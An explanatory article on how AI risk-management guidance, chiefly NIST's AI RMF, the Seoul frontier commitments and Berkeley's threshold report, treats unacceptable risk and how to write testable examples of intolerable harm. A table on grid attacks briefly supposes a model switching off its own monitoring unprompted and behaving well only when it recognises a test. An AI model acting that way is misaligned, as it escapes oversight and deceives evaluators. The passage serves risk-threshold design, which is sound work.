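# Concrete examples of unacceptable AI risk in risk-management guidance

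## What risk-management guidance says about unacceptable AI risk

Risk-management guidance is published advice on how an organisation should identify what could go wrong in its work, judge how much it matters and decide what to do about it. Standards bodies, government agencies and regulators write most of it for the boards, risk officers, engineers, auditors and inspectors who answer for these decisions. Much of it is general and covers risks as different as warehouse fires and software faults, but some newer guidance deals specifically with artificial intelligence (AI). This newer guidance includes an instruction not to continue building or using an AI system as it is when its risk is unacceptable.

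The main AI risk-management guidance in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released it for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. In a companion roadmap, NIST offers it to organisations of every size and sector.

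Other guidance has a narrower audience. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, addresses whole enterprises. Each part keeps a running list of its technology risks, called a risk register, and passes it up so that senior leaders can weigh those risks against the organisation's other ones.

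### The basic terms

A kitchen with a small child in it is enough to illustrate six terms that recur in this field.

| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The likelihood of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences | The chance that the child pulls a hot pan off the stove, taken together with how bad the burn would be |
| Risk tolerance | How much risk of a given kind an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims | The parents put up with bumped heads so that the child can play nearby, but not with scalds |
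| Residual risk | The risk that remains after treatment | The child might still reach a pan after the parents have turned the handles to the wall |
| Risk threshold | A line stated as likelihood and severity of harm | "At most one chance in 10,000 a year of a burn that needs hospital treatment" |
| Capability threshold | A line stated as what a system can do, used as a stand-in for risk | "The guard goes on the stove the day the child can reach the knobs" |
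| Stop criterion | A condition, fixed in advance, that obliges a named person to pause, withhold or withdraw a system | "If the child gets past the gate, the parent who is cooking turns off the stove" |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template for a risk threshold, with X and Y left to be chosen. The likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. If the yearly chance of such damage is 2% without the system and Y is 1, the system exceeds the threshold when it raises the chance above 3%. A capability threshold for the same risk might be that a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer can test for that directly, but the result alone does not show how many criminals would try or how much damage they would cause.

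A risk is unacceptable when its combination of likelihood and severity means that development or use should not continue as it is. Many writers use "intolerable risk" in the same sense. An intolerable harm, by contrast, is an outcome so bad that no expected benefit to the organisation justifies a material chance of it. People dispute whether any harm fully meets that description. To illustrate the difference between risk and harm, nearly everyone thinks a plane crash would be terrible but flies anyway because a crash is so unlikely.

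### From finding a risk to accepting it

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Its staff first identify what could go wrong. The model might rank a stroke patient too low, fail during a night shift, or consistently underrate the urgency of one group of patients.

Next, the staff assess each item on the list. Say the hospital sees 2,000 seriously ill emergency patients a year, and a trial suggests that the model would rank one in 100 of them too low. Then 20 patients a year would face a dangerous delay. The staff also need to judge how bad the delay would be, because the result could range from an extra ten minutes' wait to death.

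The next step is treatment, which in this field means doing something about a risk. The hospital can drop the plan, reduce the risk, share its cost through insurance or a contract with the supplier, or leave things as they are. Here it has a nurse recheck every low ranking, and in a further trial nurses catch three out of four errors. The five patients a year who remain are the residual risk.

Someone with the authority to decide then compares the five missed patients a year with the hospital's risk tolerance. If the residual risk falls within it, that person accepts the risk, records the decision and has staff monitor the results. If not, the hospital returns to risk treatment or abandons the plan. The calculation that produced the five cannot determine how many missed patients the hospital should tolerate. A comparison with current practice may help. If nurses working without the model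 would miss 12 such patients a year, five looks better.

The hospital has to repeat these steps after sign-off, because patients change, suppliers update their models, and staff may come to trust the ranking and check it less carefully. NIST's AI RMF groups much the same activities under four headings. "Map" covers the setting and what could go wrong there, "Measure" covers the assessment, "Manage" covers the treatment of risks and the decision whether to proceed, and "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities behind all of them.

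### Tolerance and stopping in the AI RMF

*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Those consequences may fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment or the planet. NIST writes that the framework can help an organisation rank its risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

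According to NIST, risk tolerance depends heavily on the context and the particular use. Laws can influence it; the European Union, for example, prohibits some uses of AI outright. The policies and norms of system owners, industries, communities and policymakers can also influence it, and it is likely to change as these laws, policies and norms do. Organisations may also have different risk tolerances because their priorities and resources differ.

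NIST advises organisations to follow any risk criteria that already exist in their sector or profession. Where there are none, "organizations should define reasonable risk tolerance". They can then use NIST's framework to manage their risks and document the process. NIST concedes that, because tolerances are difficult to specify, a risk-management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts.

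Under ISO 31000, the general risk-management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization, each organisation sets its own criteria for how much and what kind of risk it may take. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but lets the organisation decide what those criteria are.

The instruction to stop comes in a passage of the AI RMF about priorities. NIST first warns against trying to eliminate risk entirely, because some incidents will happen whatever an organisation does, and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. The highest risks in a given context call for the most urgent and thorough attention. Where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", both the building and the use of it "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the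 risks well enough. NIST gives three situations as examples:

- significant negative impacts are imminent
- severe harms are actually occurring
- catastrophic risks are present

NIST introduces these three cases with "such as", so an organisation may find a risk unacceptable on other grounds. The three differ in timing. An impact can be imminent before anyone has suffered, as when the hospital learns on Friday that Monday's software update will misjudge strokes. When a harm is occurring, people are already being hurt. A risk can be catastrophic even when nothing has gone wrong or is about to, because the possible harm is so large.

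The instruction applies to development as well as deployment, so it covers systems that have never left the laboratory. The word "until" makes the stop a pause, with a condition for starting again. The stop should also happen "in a safe manner", since stopping can itself do harm. If the hospital switched off its model at midnight, for example, it would need people on hand to rank patients themselves. NIST attaches no figures to "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic" in this passage, and critics object to the general wording.

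To apply the instruction, an organisation must know how large its risk is, and NIST lists several reasons why AI risk is hard to measure. A developer and the company that deploys its model may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its methods. Experts have not agreed on robust ways of measuring risk across different uses. Laboratory results may not match what happens in real-world use, and measurements taken early in a system's life may differ from later ones. Many systems are also opaque. NIST adds that an organisation that cannot measure a risk properly should not infer that the risk is either high or low.

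### The revision, and a new name for AI

These passages come from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is revising. According to a notice on the framework, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passages on tolerance and on ceasing development mention none of these subjects. NIST appears to have released no revised draft by early December 2026, so version 1.0 remains the working text.

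NIST has added to the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a particular technology or sector. In July 2024 it published a profile on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

Readers of US guidance from late 2026 will also see a new name for AI. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts.

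In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one. The order gives its new term, "Super Intelligence", a much wider meaning by referring to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A federal document can therefore call a bank's credit-scoring model "Super Intelligence" without implying that the model is especially powerful or dangerous. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

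Usage remains mixed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified the day after the order, has the new term as its title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October bulletin about the enterprise draft, lists "super intelligence" with cybersecurity and privacy among the disciplines that technology risk management covers. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

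### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, around the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced a set of promises by companies that build AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists 16 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, and others that had joined by February 2025.

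The promises are voluntary, like the AI RMF, but much narrower. They cover severe risks from "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The hospital's ranking model would fall outside that definition. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

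NIST describes situations in which an organisation should stop, whereas the companies each promised to set their own thresholds in advance, at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to check whether a model had crossed a threshold and to monitor how close it was. Trusted outsiders, including each company's home government as appropriate, are to have a say in setting the thresholds. Each company is to explain how it chose them and give "specific examples of situations where the models or systems would pose intolerable risk".

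The signatory companies may base a threshold on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some mixture of these. They accepted one general condition, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold.

The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" means that the promise applies to residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards are added. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model may add safeguards and continue to develop or deploy it, but only if it judges that the residual risk stays below the threshold. The companies promised to set out the process for that decision beforehand. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

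Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for carrying it out. A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. It should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government. The signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain what changed and why.

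## Why general wording leaves organisations without a line

NIST tells organisations to stop when a risk is unacceptable but leaves them to decide which risks are unacceptable. Critics objected to this while NIST was still drafting the AI RMF, and one of them set out the objection most fully a year after the framework was released.

### The argument that a developer can comply and leave the danger in place

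In early 2024 NIST was collecting comments for guidance that it had to write under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. One reply was the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST* (2024). The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, with a particular focus on AI. Its argument has three premises:

1. The AI RMF contains no guidance on thresholds for tolerable risk, so each developer sets its own.
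2. A developer follows the framework if it identifies a risk, documents it and decides that it is acceptable.
3. The developer can make that decision in its own interest, although much of the harm would fall on other people.

It follows that a developer can comply with the framework while leaving a substantial danger in place.

NIST's own text supports the point about thresholds, because it asks for a "reasonable" risk tolerance where no other rules exist but gives no test of what is reasonable. NIST says that recording the residual risk will make a provider consider the dangers fully and will inform users about them, but a developer can record a danger honestly and still do nothing about it.

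NIST counts harm to outsiders as part of risk, so a company that lists only its own possible losses has misread the framework. But NIST's definition of risk tolerance refers only to the organisation's own readiness to bear risk, even though NIST also writes that residual risk directly affects end users and communities. The organisation therefore decides how much risk to accept when other people would bear much of it.

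Suppose a company worth $1 billion expects to earn $50 million a year from a model. Its staff estimate a 1% chance each year that criminals will use the model to cause $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, four times the earnings. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year. It can document this assessment, find the risk acceptable and release the model.

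The Future of Life Institute asked NIST to add criteria for tolerable risk that take account of individuals, communities and society. It also wanted NIST to define a minimum set of red lines, and companies to add their own before each assessment. If a project crossed one, the company would have to stop the project or fix the problem. The institute wanted the lines set beforehand because companies might otherwise move them once they expected profits.

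### Four replies

Acceptable risk depends on context. An error rate that hardly matters in a music app could kill people in an emergency ward. Anthony Barrett and colleagues, who criticise NIST's drafts in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), accept that the specifics of risk tolerance will vary with the setting and its regulations. This gives defenders of general wording a good reason not to impose one number on every AI system, but a weaker reason to give no examples, since an example can include its context.

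The AI RMF's omissions can matter even though it is voluntary and compliance has no legal force, because a voluntary framework gains influence when others attach rewards to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST’s AI RMF* (2023) suggested that insurers offer better cover to organisations that assess their risks with the framework, and that governments favour suppliers who can demonstrate compliance. If they did, it would matter a good deal what a compliant company may leave undone, even if NIST's silence does not amount to permission.

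The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) also objected to the voluntary approach, calling it unrealistic to expect companies to decide for themselves whether to seek profit from a tool they have already invested in.

Existing sector rules fill part of the gap, and NIST tells organisations to follow them. A US bank that uses AI to decide on loans still has to obey lending law, and the OCC framework for bank examiners covers compliance, testing and risk tiers for AI uses. But a company that builds a general-purpose model may have customers in hundreds of sectors, and a sector's rules may bind the customer but not the developer.

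The last reply is that NIST does name three cases for stopping: when serious impacts are imminent, when people are already suffering severe harm, and when a risk is catastrophic. The institute does not discuss these cases in its passage on thresholds. If they settle most real decisions, the institute's complaint is much weaker.

### Trying the three cases on four situations

The table shows when, if ever, each part of NIST's wording would apply to four situations.

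| Situation | Significant impacts are imminent | Severe harms are occurring | Catastrophic risks are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find a dangerous capability before any harm | Perhaps, shortly before release | Only after someone has misused it | Yes, before any harm, if the developer judges the risk catastrophic |
| A lender's model disadvantages one group | Yes, if the lender compares groups before launch | Only after launch, if refused loans count as severe harm | Unlikely |
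| A chatbot is linked to a suicide | Only if staff see warning signs in time | Only after the death | Unclear for a single death |
| Many firms slowly cut jobs | No clear moment | Late, if at all | Unclear |

A developer's testers might find that a new model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. Nobody has been harmed, and no harm is imminent while the model is still in the laboratory, so only NIST's wording on catastrophic risk applies early enough to be useful. Two careful readers could still disagree about what that wording means here. One would say that the capability itself is a catastrophic risk. The other would argue that risk includes likelihood, and that a model open to 40 vetted employees has almost no chance of causing an epidemic. The text supports either reading because NIST gives no likelihood at which a catastrophic risk becomes "present".

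The lender's problem is easier to miss. Suppose its model refuses 30% of applicants from one group and 20% of equally creditworthy applicants from another, which means 1,000 extra refusals for every 10,000 applicants from the first group. The lender can foresee a significant impact if it compares the groups before launch. If it checks only overall accuracy, it will learn of the problem from complaints and then have to decide whether a refused loan is a "severe" harm. Sector rules work better here. US law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race and sex, regardless of how severe they think the harm is.

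When a family links a relative's suicide to conversations with a chatbot, the death is plainly a severe harm, but the company may dispute that its product contributed. It may also argue that a death in March is not a harm "actually occurring" in June, although the chatbot has not changed. The wording on imminent impacts could apply before the death, but only if staff were looking for users in danger.

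Whether one death could count as catastrophic depends on which NIST document an organisation uses. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, quote an older NIST guide to assessing information-security risk, which includes harm to individuals involving loss of life among its examples of a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect". The AI RMF's passage on stopping does not refer readers to that guide's scale, and many would reserve "catastrophic" for disasters with many victims.

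NIST's wording is least suited to slow job losses. If 2,000 firms each use AI to cut 15 customer-service jobs over five years, 30,000 jobs disappear, but no firm's own assessment shows more than 15. In April 2022 comments, the Future of Life Institute called this pattern "accumulated risk", where small harms add up to a major one over time. It asked NIST to give guidance or examples for this and related patterns. UC Berkeley's researchers wanted organisations to ask how a system might displace workers and affect their standard of living.

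Examples would help a firm notice its part in such a loss, but the instruction to stop would still be a poor remedy because it applies to one AI system at a time. A single firm that stopped would save 15 of the 30,000 jobs.

The wording on harms already occurring is the easiest to check against events, but it applies only once someone has been harmed. The other two criteria can apply before then, provided that readers agree on what "significant", "imminent" and "catastrophic" mean.

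### How differently people read the same words

Psychologists have measured this kind of disagreement for words about likelihood. Many of their experiments use reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel's 2007 report defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

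Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of which the researchers had reworded to balance the terms. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind, and gave the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the words, and another could also open the panel's table of meanings at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range printed beside each term, with one group given the panel's own ranges and the other given narrower ones.

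When the sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of meanings helped only a little. Excluding one easier term, 6% of volunteers' ranges fell wholly within the panel's meaning without the table, compared with 13.5% with it.

Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more. The share of best estimates outside the panel's range fell from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which was still well above the panel's limit of 10%.

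Ten years later Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a larger test with 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. The participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, whose official likelihood terms have ranges that do not overlap. The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

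| How readers could see the official numbers | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the term | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. Readers may likewise overlook definitions that guidance puts in an appendix. Even among people who used the table, the average overlap was only 44%. Readers also disagreed more over "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than over the positive terms. This is a problem for AI risk because the worst outcomes are often the ones people describe as unlikely.

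Most participants in both experiments were laypeople, and risk officers might do better, but training does not seem to solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research in which intelligence analysts understood such terms differently from how their organisations defined them. They also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its likelihood terms from 2004 to 2011. Its staff resisted at first, partly because the numbers might suggest a scientific calculation that nobody had made, but they got used to it. Budescu (2016) advised the climate panel to print a range every time it uses a term, and to redefine its categories so that they match ordinary usage and do not overlap.

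None of these experiments tested the words "severe" or "catastrophic". The nearest evidence is a remark by Budescu and colleagues about the sentence that a system of ocean currents is "very unlikely" to undergo a "large abrupt transition" this century. Readers may disagree about both the probability and which changes count as large and abrupt, so the researchers advise writers to define an event as precisely as possible before giving its likelihood. Readers of "Significant negative impacts are imminent" must likewise decide both what would happen and how soon.

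### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with words for likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell gives a priority such as low, medium or high. An organisation might treat the corner where likelihood and severity are highest as its line for unacceptable risk.

The best-known critique is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. He also showed mathematically that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

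Suppose a company calls any yearly chance below 10% "low" and anything else "high", and any loss above $1 million "major". An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million then gets a higher priority than a 9% chance of losing $100 million, because both losses are "major" but only the 11% chance is "high". Yet the expected loss is $121,000 for the higher-priority risk and $9 million for the other. Cox showed that such errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common, where a risk matrix can do worse than chance. Many AI risks seem to follow that pattern.

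*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further, arguing for replacing ordinal scales, which rank categories without fixing the distance between them, with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, accepts that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. He values them for keeping a workshop on track and provoking discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to aid discussion, but it does not make the top corner a reliable place to draw the line for unacceptable risk.

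### What commenters asked of NIST, and what it took up

Several organisations asked NIST for more definite wording while it was drafting the AI RMF. In April 2022 the Future of Life Institute proposed a class of risks that would call for significant extra safeguards or a full or partial ban. It wanted NIST to declare the applications in that class unacceptable, and hoped this would stigmatise building them. Schuett and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found the draft's discussion of risk thresholds too vague and asked for a few examples. They also wanted NIST to restore a passage on catastrophic risks that had been in an earlier concept paper.

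The institute also asked for clear guidance on when to stop developing a system or not deploy it. In the same passage, it asked NIST to say that organisations should not net benefits against harms, which means subtracting one from the other and reporting only the balance. If a chemistry model promises large profits from new medicines but also helps poisoners, a net figure could hide the harm from poisoning.

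A strict ban on netting benefits against harms would also rule out sensible decisions, such as when the hospital compares how many patients are missed with and without its ranking model. The case for a ban is stronger where one group gets the benefit and another suffers the harm.

The ACLU wanted more guidance on whether to build an AI system at all. It gave the example of a system for detecting fraud in public benefits. An agency might spend millions building the system, millions auditing it, and millions compensating people it had wrongly cut off, so not building it could be cheaper. The ACLU wanted NIST to present abandoning a system as an ordinary outcome and to publish case studies that end that way. It also wanted every organisation with an AI system to list publicly the conditions under which it would abandon the project.

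The first draft of the Playbook, NIST's collection of suggested actions to accompany the framework, drew similar complaints. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research and policy organisation, found the guidance generally usable but some of it too vague to act on, such as the advice to assess benefits and negative impacts "in relation to trustworthy characteristics". It asked for more specific actions and for case studies.

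NIST did change the passage on stopping. The second draft, of August 2022, already contained the three cases, including catastrophic risks, and UC Berkeley's researchers urged the agency to keep them. It did, but with several differences in wording:

| Second draft, August 2022 | Final text, January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Some cases where a system presents "the highest risk" | Cases where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
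| Three cases, given as a description of the highest risk | The same three cases, introduced with "such as" |
| "Negative impacts" are imminent | "Significant negative impacts" are imminent |
| Stop until risks can be "sufficiently mitigated" | Stop until risks can be "sufficiently managed" |

Changing "highest" to "unacceptable" improved the wording, because every organisation has a highest risk, even if all its risks are trivial. The ACLU had also complained that it was unclear how anyone would decide which risks were highest. "Unacceptable" at least implies a threshold, although NIST does not set one. "Such as" leaves the list open, and organisations can disagree about what counts as "significant".

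"Managed" may be looser than "mitigated". The second draft's possible responses to a risk included transferring it and accepting it. A company could claim to have managed a danger by insuring against it, even if the danger to everyone else was unchanged.

The final chapter on risk contains no class of prohibited applications and no rule against offsetting harms with benefits. NIST writes that businesses, governments, academics and civil society will continue to develop and debate ways to weigh harms against costs and benefits. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless welcomed the release in January 2023 as a chance for institutional leaders to set clear boundaries themselves. In February 2024, it asked NIST to set minimum boundaries. NIST's generative AI profile, released in July 2024, still relies on the user's own requirements, resources and risk tolerance.

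## How to write and test an example of an intolerable harm

An example of an intolerable harm works if people who read it separately reach the same verdict on a new case. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) similarly say that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Their report, from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, responds to the Seoul commitments and offers developers, outside organisations and governments a starting point for setting thresholds. They revised it after a round table and an online workshop with people from companies, universities, civil society and government.

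Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality, of economic loss, or of an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The cause may be deliberate misuse, a system failure, or an unintended chain of events. This definition shows which subjects belong on a list, but "severe" and "unwelcome" are as open to interpretation as NIST's "significant" and "catastrophic". The examples still have to show how severe or unwelcome a harm must be to count as intolerable.

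The Berkeley researchers want "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce and an organisation that waits for certainty will end up reacting to harm it could have prevented. On this view, a rough figure that two evaluators apply in the same way is better than a careful sentence that they interpret differently.

### Choosing the kind of example

An example can describe an outcome, a use, a capability or a behaviour of the system. The table shows all four for one danger, an attack on an electricity grid.

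| Kind | Example | When someone can check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An attack planned with an AI model leaves a million people without power for a week | After the harm | The first case has already happened, and people may dispute the model's part in it |
| Use | A customer uses the model to attack a grid operator | Usually during or after the attempt | The developer may never see it, or the customer may call it security testing |
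| Capability | The model can break into a realistic copy of a grid operator's network without human help | Before release | The ability may never lead to harm |
| Behaviour | During routine maintenance of grid software, the model switches off its own monitoring unprompted | In tests and in activity logs | It may be rare, or the model may behave well only because it recognises the test |

An example that describes an outcome captures what people actually fear and stays valid when the technology changes. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a regulator can enforce rules on uses and outcomes only after misconduct or harm, whereas a developer can test for a capability before release. The delay applies to what other people do with a model, but an organisation can refuse a use of its own in advance. For example, a hospital can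 decide that its ranking model will never be used to send a patient home.

Bans on particular uses are also the easiest for a buyer to follow, because they require no testing. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists them separately from thresholds for unacceptable risk, which it allows to be numerical or descriptive.

Capabilities are popular examples because developers can test for them early, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, calls them sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. For a model's capabilities to bring down a power grid, someone must also want to attack the grid, get hold of the model and find a vulnerable operator.

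The Berkeley researchers' working paper of November 2024 covered only capabilities that malicious people could exploit. After feedback from the workshops, they reconsidered this reliance on capabilities and added harms such as large-scale discrimination and job loss.

It makes sense to write the outcome first, since it explains why the example matters, and then add the capability, use or behaviour that would be visible earliest. For the grid, that is probably the break-in to the copied network. If the capability later turns out to be harmless because operators have fixed the weakness it relied on, the outcome is still a guide to what a better test should look for.

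### The parts of an example, tried on job loss

Raman and colleagues recommend several thresholds, and the one for job loss shows most clearly what a usable example needs. A system crosses it if it is "capable of displacing a substantial number of jobs" without adequate mitigations, such as a basic income or distributed ownership, and this impoverishes "large subpopulations".

One economist might take "a substantial number" to mean 10,000 jobs and another 5 million. The timing is also unclear, because "capable of displacing" suggests that the system crosses the threshold on the day it could do the work, but the impoverishment might come years later. Raman and colleagues did not intend the wording to be final. They write that each threshold would ideally come with an explicit risk tolerance and likelihood estimates, and in two sample thresholds for other risks they leave the percentages blank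 for others to fill in.

The right-hand column below fills in the missing parts. The figures are invented to illustrate the format, and a real organisation would have to justify its own.

| Question | Before: the Berkeley threshold | After: a rewritten example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | "Large subpopulations" | Workers in one occupation in one country |
| How? | They lose their jobs and have "no means to subsist" | They lose their jobs, and their household income after benefits falls below the national poverty line |
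| How many? | "A substantial number of jobs" | At least 50,000 people |
| How fast? | Not specified | They all lose their jobs within two years |
| How reversibly? | Not specified | A year after losing the job, they are still out of work and below the poverty line |
| What did the AI contribute? | It is "capable of displacing" the jobs | Only losses beyond the occupation's earlier trend count, and only where employers report that AI took over the work |
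| What evidence would show it? | Not specified | Payroll and benefit records and a survey of employers, all analysed by the national statistics office |
| What must follow? | Not specified | Developers take no new customers for this work in that country until an income scheme covers the people affected |

Suppose a country has 500,000 call-centre jobs and has been losing 10,000 a year for a decade. It then loses 140,000 in two years. The old trend accounts for 20,000 of these, which leaves 120,000. Employers report that AI took over the work in five cases out of six, or 100,000 jobs. A year later, 60,000 of the people who held those jobs are out of work and below the poverty line. That exceeds the example's threshold of 50,000, so the case counts as intolerable. Anyone who disagrees can identify the specific input they dispute, such as the employer survey or the trend.

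Speed matters because it determines whether people have time to respond. If the same 100,000 jobs disappeared over 25 years, that would be 4,000 a year, and retirement might absorb most of them. Reversibility matters because losing a year of work does less harm than losing the rest of a career. Raman and colleagues suggest graded scales for the number of people affected, with ranges such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, which make harms easier to compare.

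The last row has to name someone able to act. No single employer could prevent a national loss, so in the example the duty falls on the developers who supply the systems. Raman and colleagues add that crossing a threshold should sometimes lead to stronger safeguards rather than an immediate halt. An example should specify which response is required.

Like every outcome, the rewritten example can only be confirmed late, because up to three years could pass between the first redundancy and the final count. It therefore needs an earlier sign, which might be that the system handles 80% of calls to the required standard in trials and that the employers who have ordered it have 100,000 call-centre staff between them. Anyone could check this before the first redundancy. It would raise some false alarms, because employers might move their staff to other work, so it is a good reason to start planning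 the income scheme but a poor one to ban the product.

### What the AI added

The question about the AI's contribution is usually the hardest to answer. For deliberate misuse, researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. In an uplift study, researchers give volunteers a task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the two groups. Raman and colleagues note that tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities typically use internet search as the baseline.

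An example should name a fixed baseline and its date. The Berkeley researchers accept that comparing a new model with models already on the market can be informative, but they warn against relying on it. If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the last, the danger could grow to about 2.6 times its original level after ten releases without any developer breaking the rule.

Fixed baselines are becoming harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without help from advanced AI to become steadily harder to observe as people build AI into their ordinary work. Past incidents are also of limited use, because public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. The researchers think that estimates of uplift may eventually have to come from studies with recruited volunteers. The call-centre example has the same problem, since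 a "ten-year trend" measured in 2035 would already include the effects of a good deal of AI use. An organisation that expects to need a baseline should record it now.

Company documents often leave this part vague. Jackson and colleagues say that "meaningful uplift", a phrase used about biological weapons, identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds a similar gap in one company's framework, which rules out certain risks of "severe harm" but does not define the term. The company's capability thresholds then serve as its risk tolerance by default, though it has not written down how much harm it would accept.

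### Pairing each example with a near miss

An example on its own shows that one case is intolerable, but not which other cases are. Adding a near miss, a case that is bad but tolerable, helps show where the limit is. The most useful near misses differ from the example by a single fact.

In a near miss for the call-centre example, the same 100,000 people lose their jobs to AI in two years, but 80,000 of them find work at similar pay within six months. This is hard on many people, and a government should help them, but it falls short of intolerable because at most 20,000 could still be out of work and poor after a year. Comparing the two cases shows readers that the threshold depends on lasting poverty rather than the number of redundancies alone.

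If the near miss had been a firm that replaced three receptionists, the reader would have learned very little, because nobody would have confused it with an intolerable harm.

For dangerous capabilities, a near miss can be based on the Berkeley report's distinction between a detectable increase in risk and a substantial one. The report's example of a merely detectable effect is a 10% improvement on one dimension, such as the accuracy of people's answers. Even a statistically significant increase may not be substantial. If 20% of 1,000 volunteers complete a worrying task with web search and 24% of another 1,000 complete it with the model, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it may still be too small to change what a criminal could do.

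Raman and colleagues tolerate such small effects because, if any detectable increase were intolerable, a developer would have an incentive not to look for one, or to run tests too crude to find it. They want developers to build sensitive tests, and to treat a small effect as a reason to test further and add safeguards before it grows.

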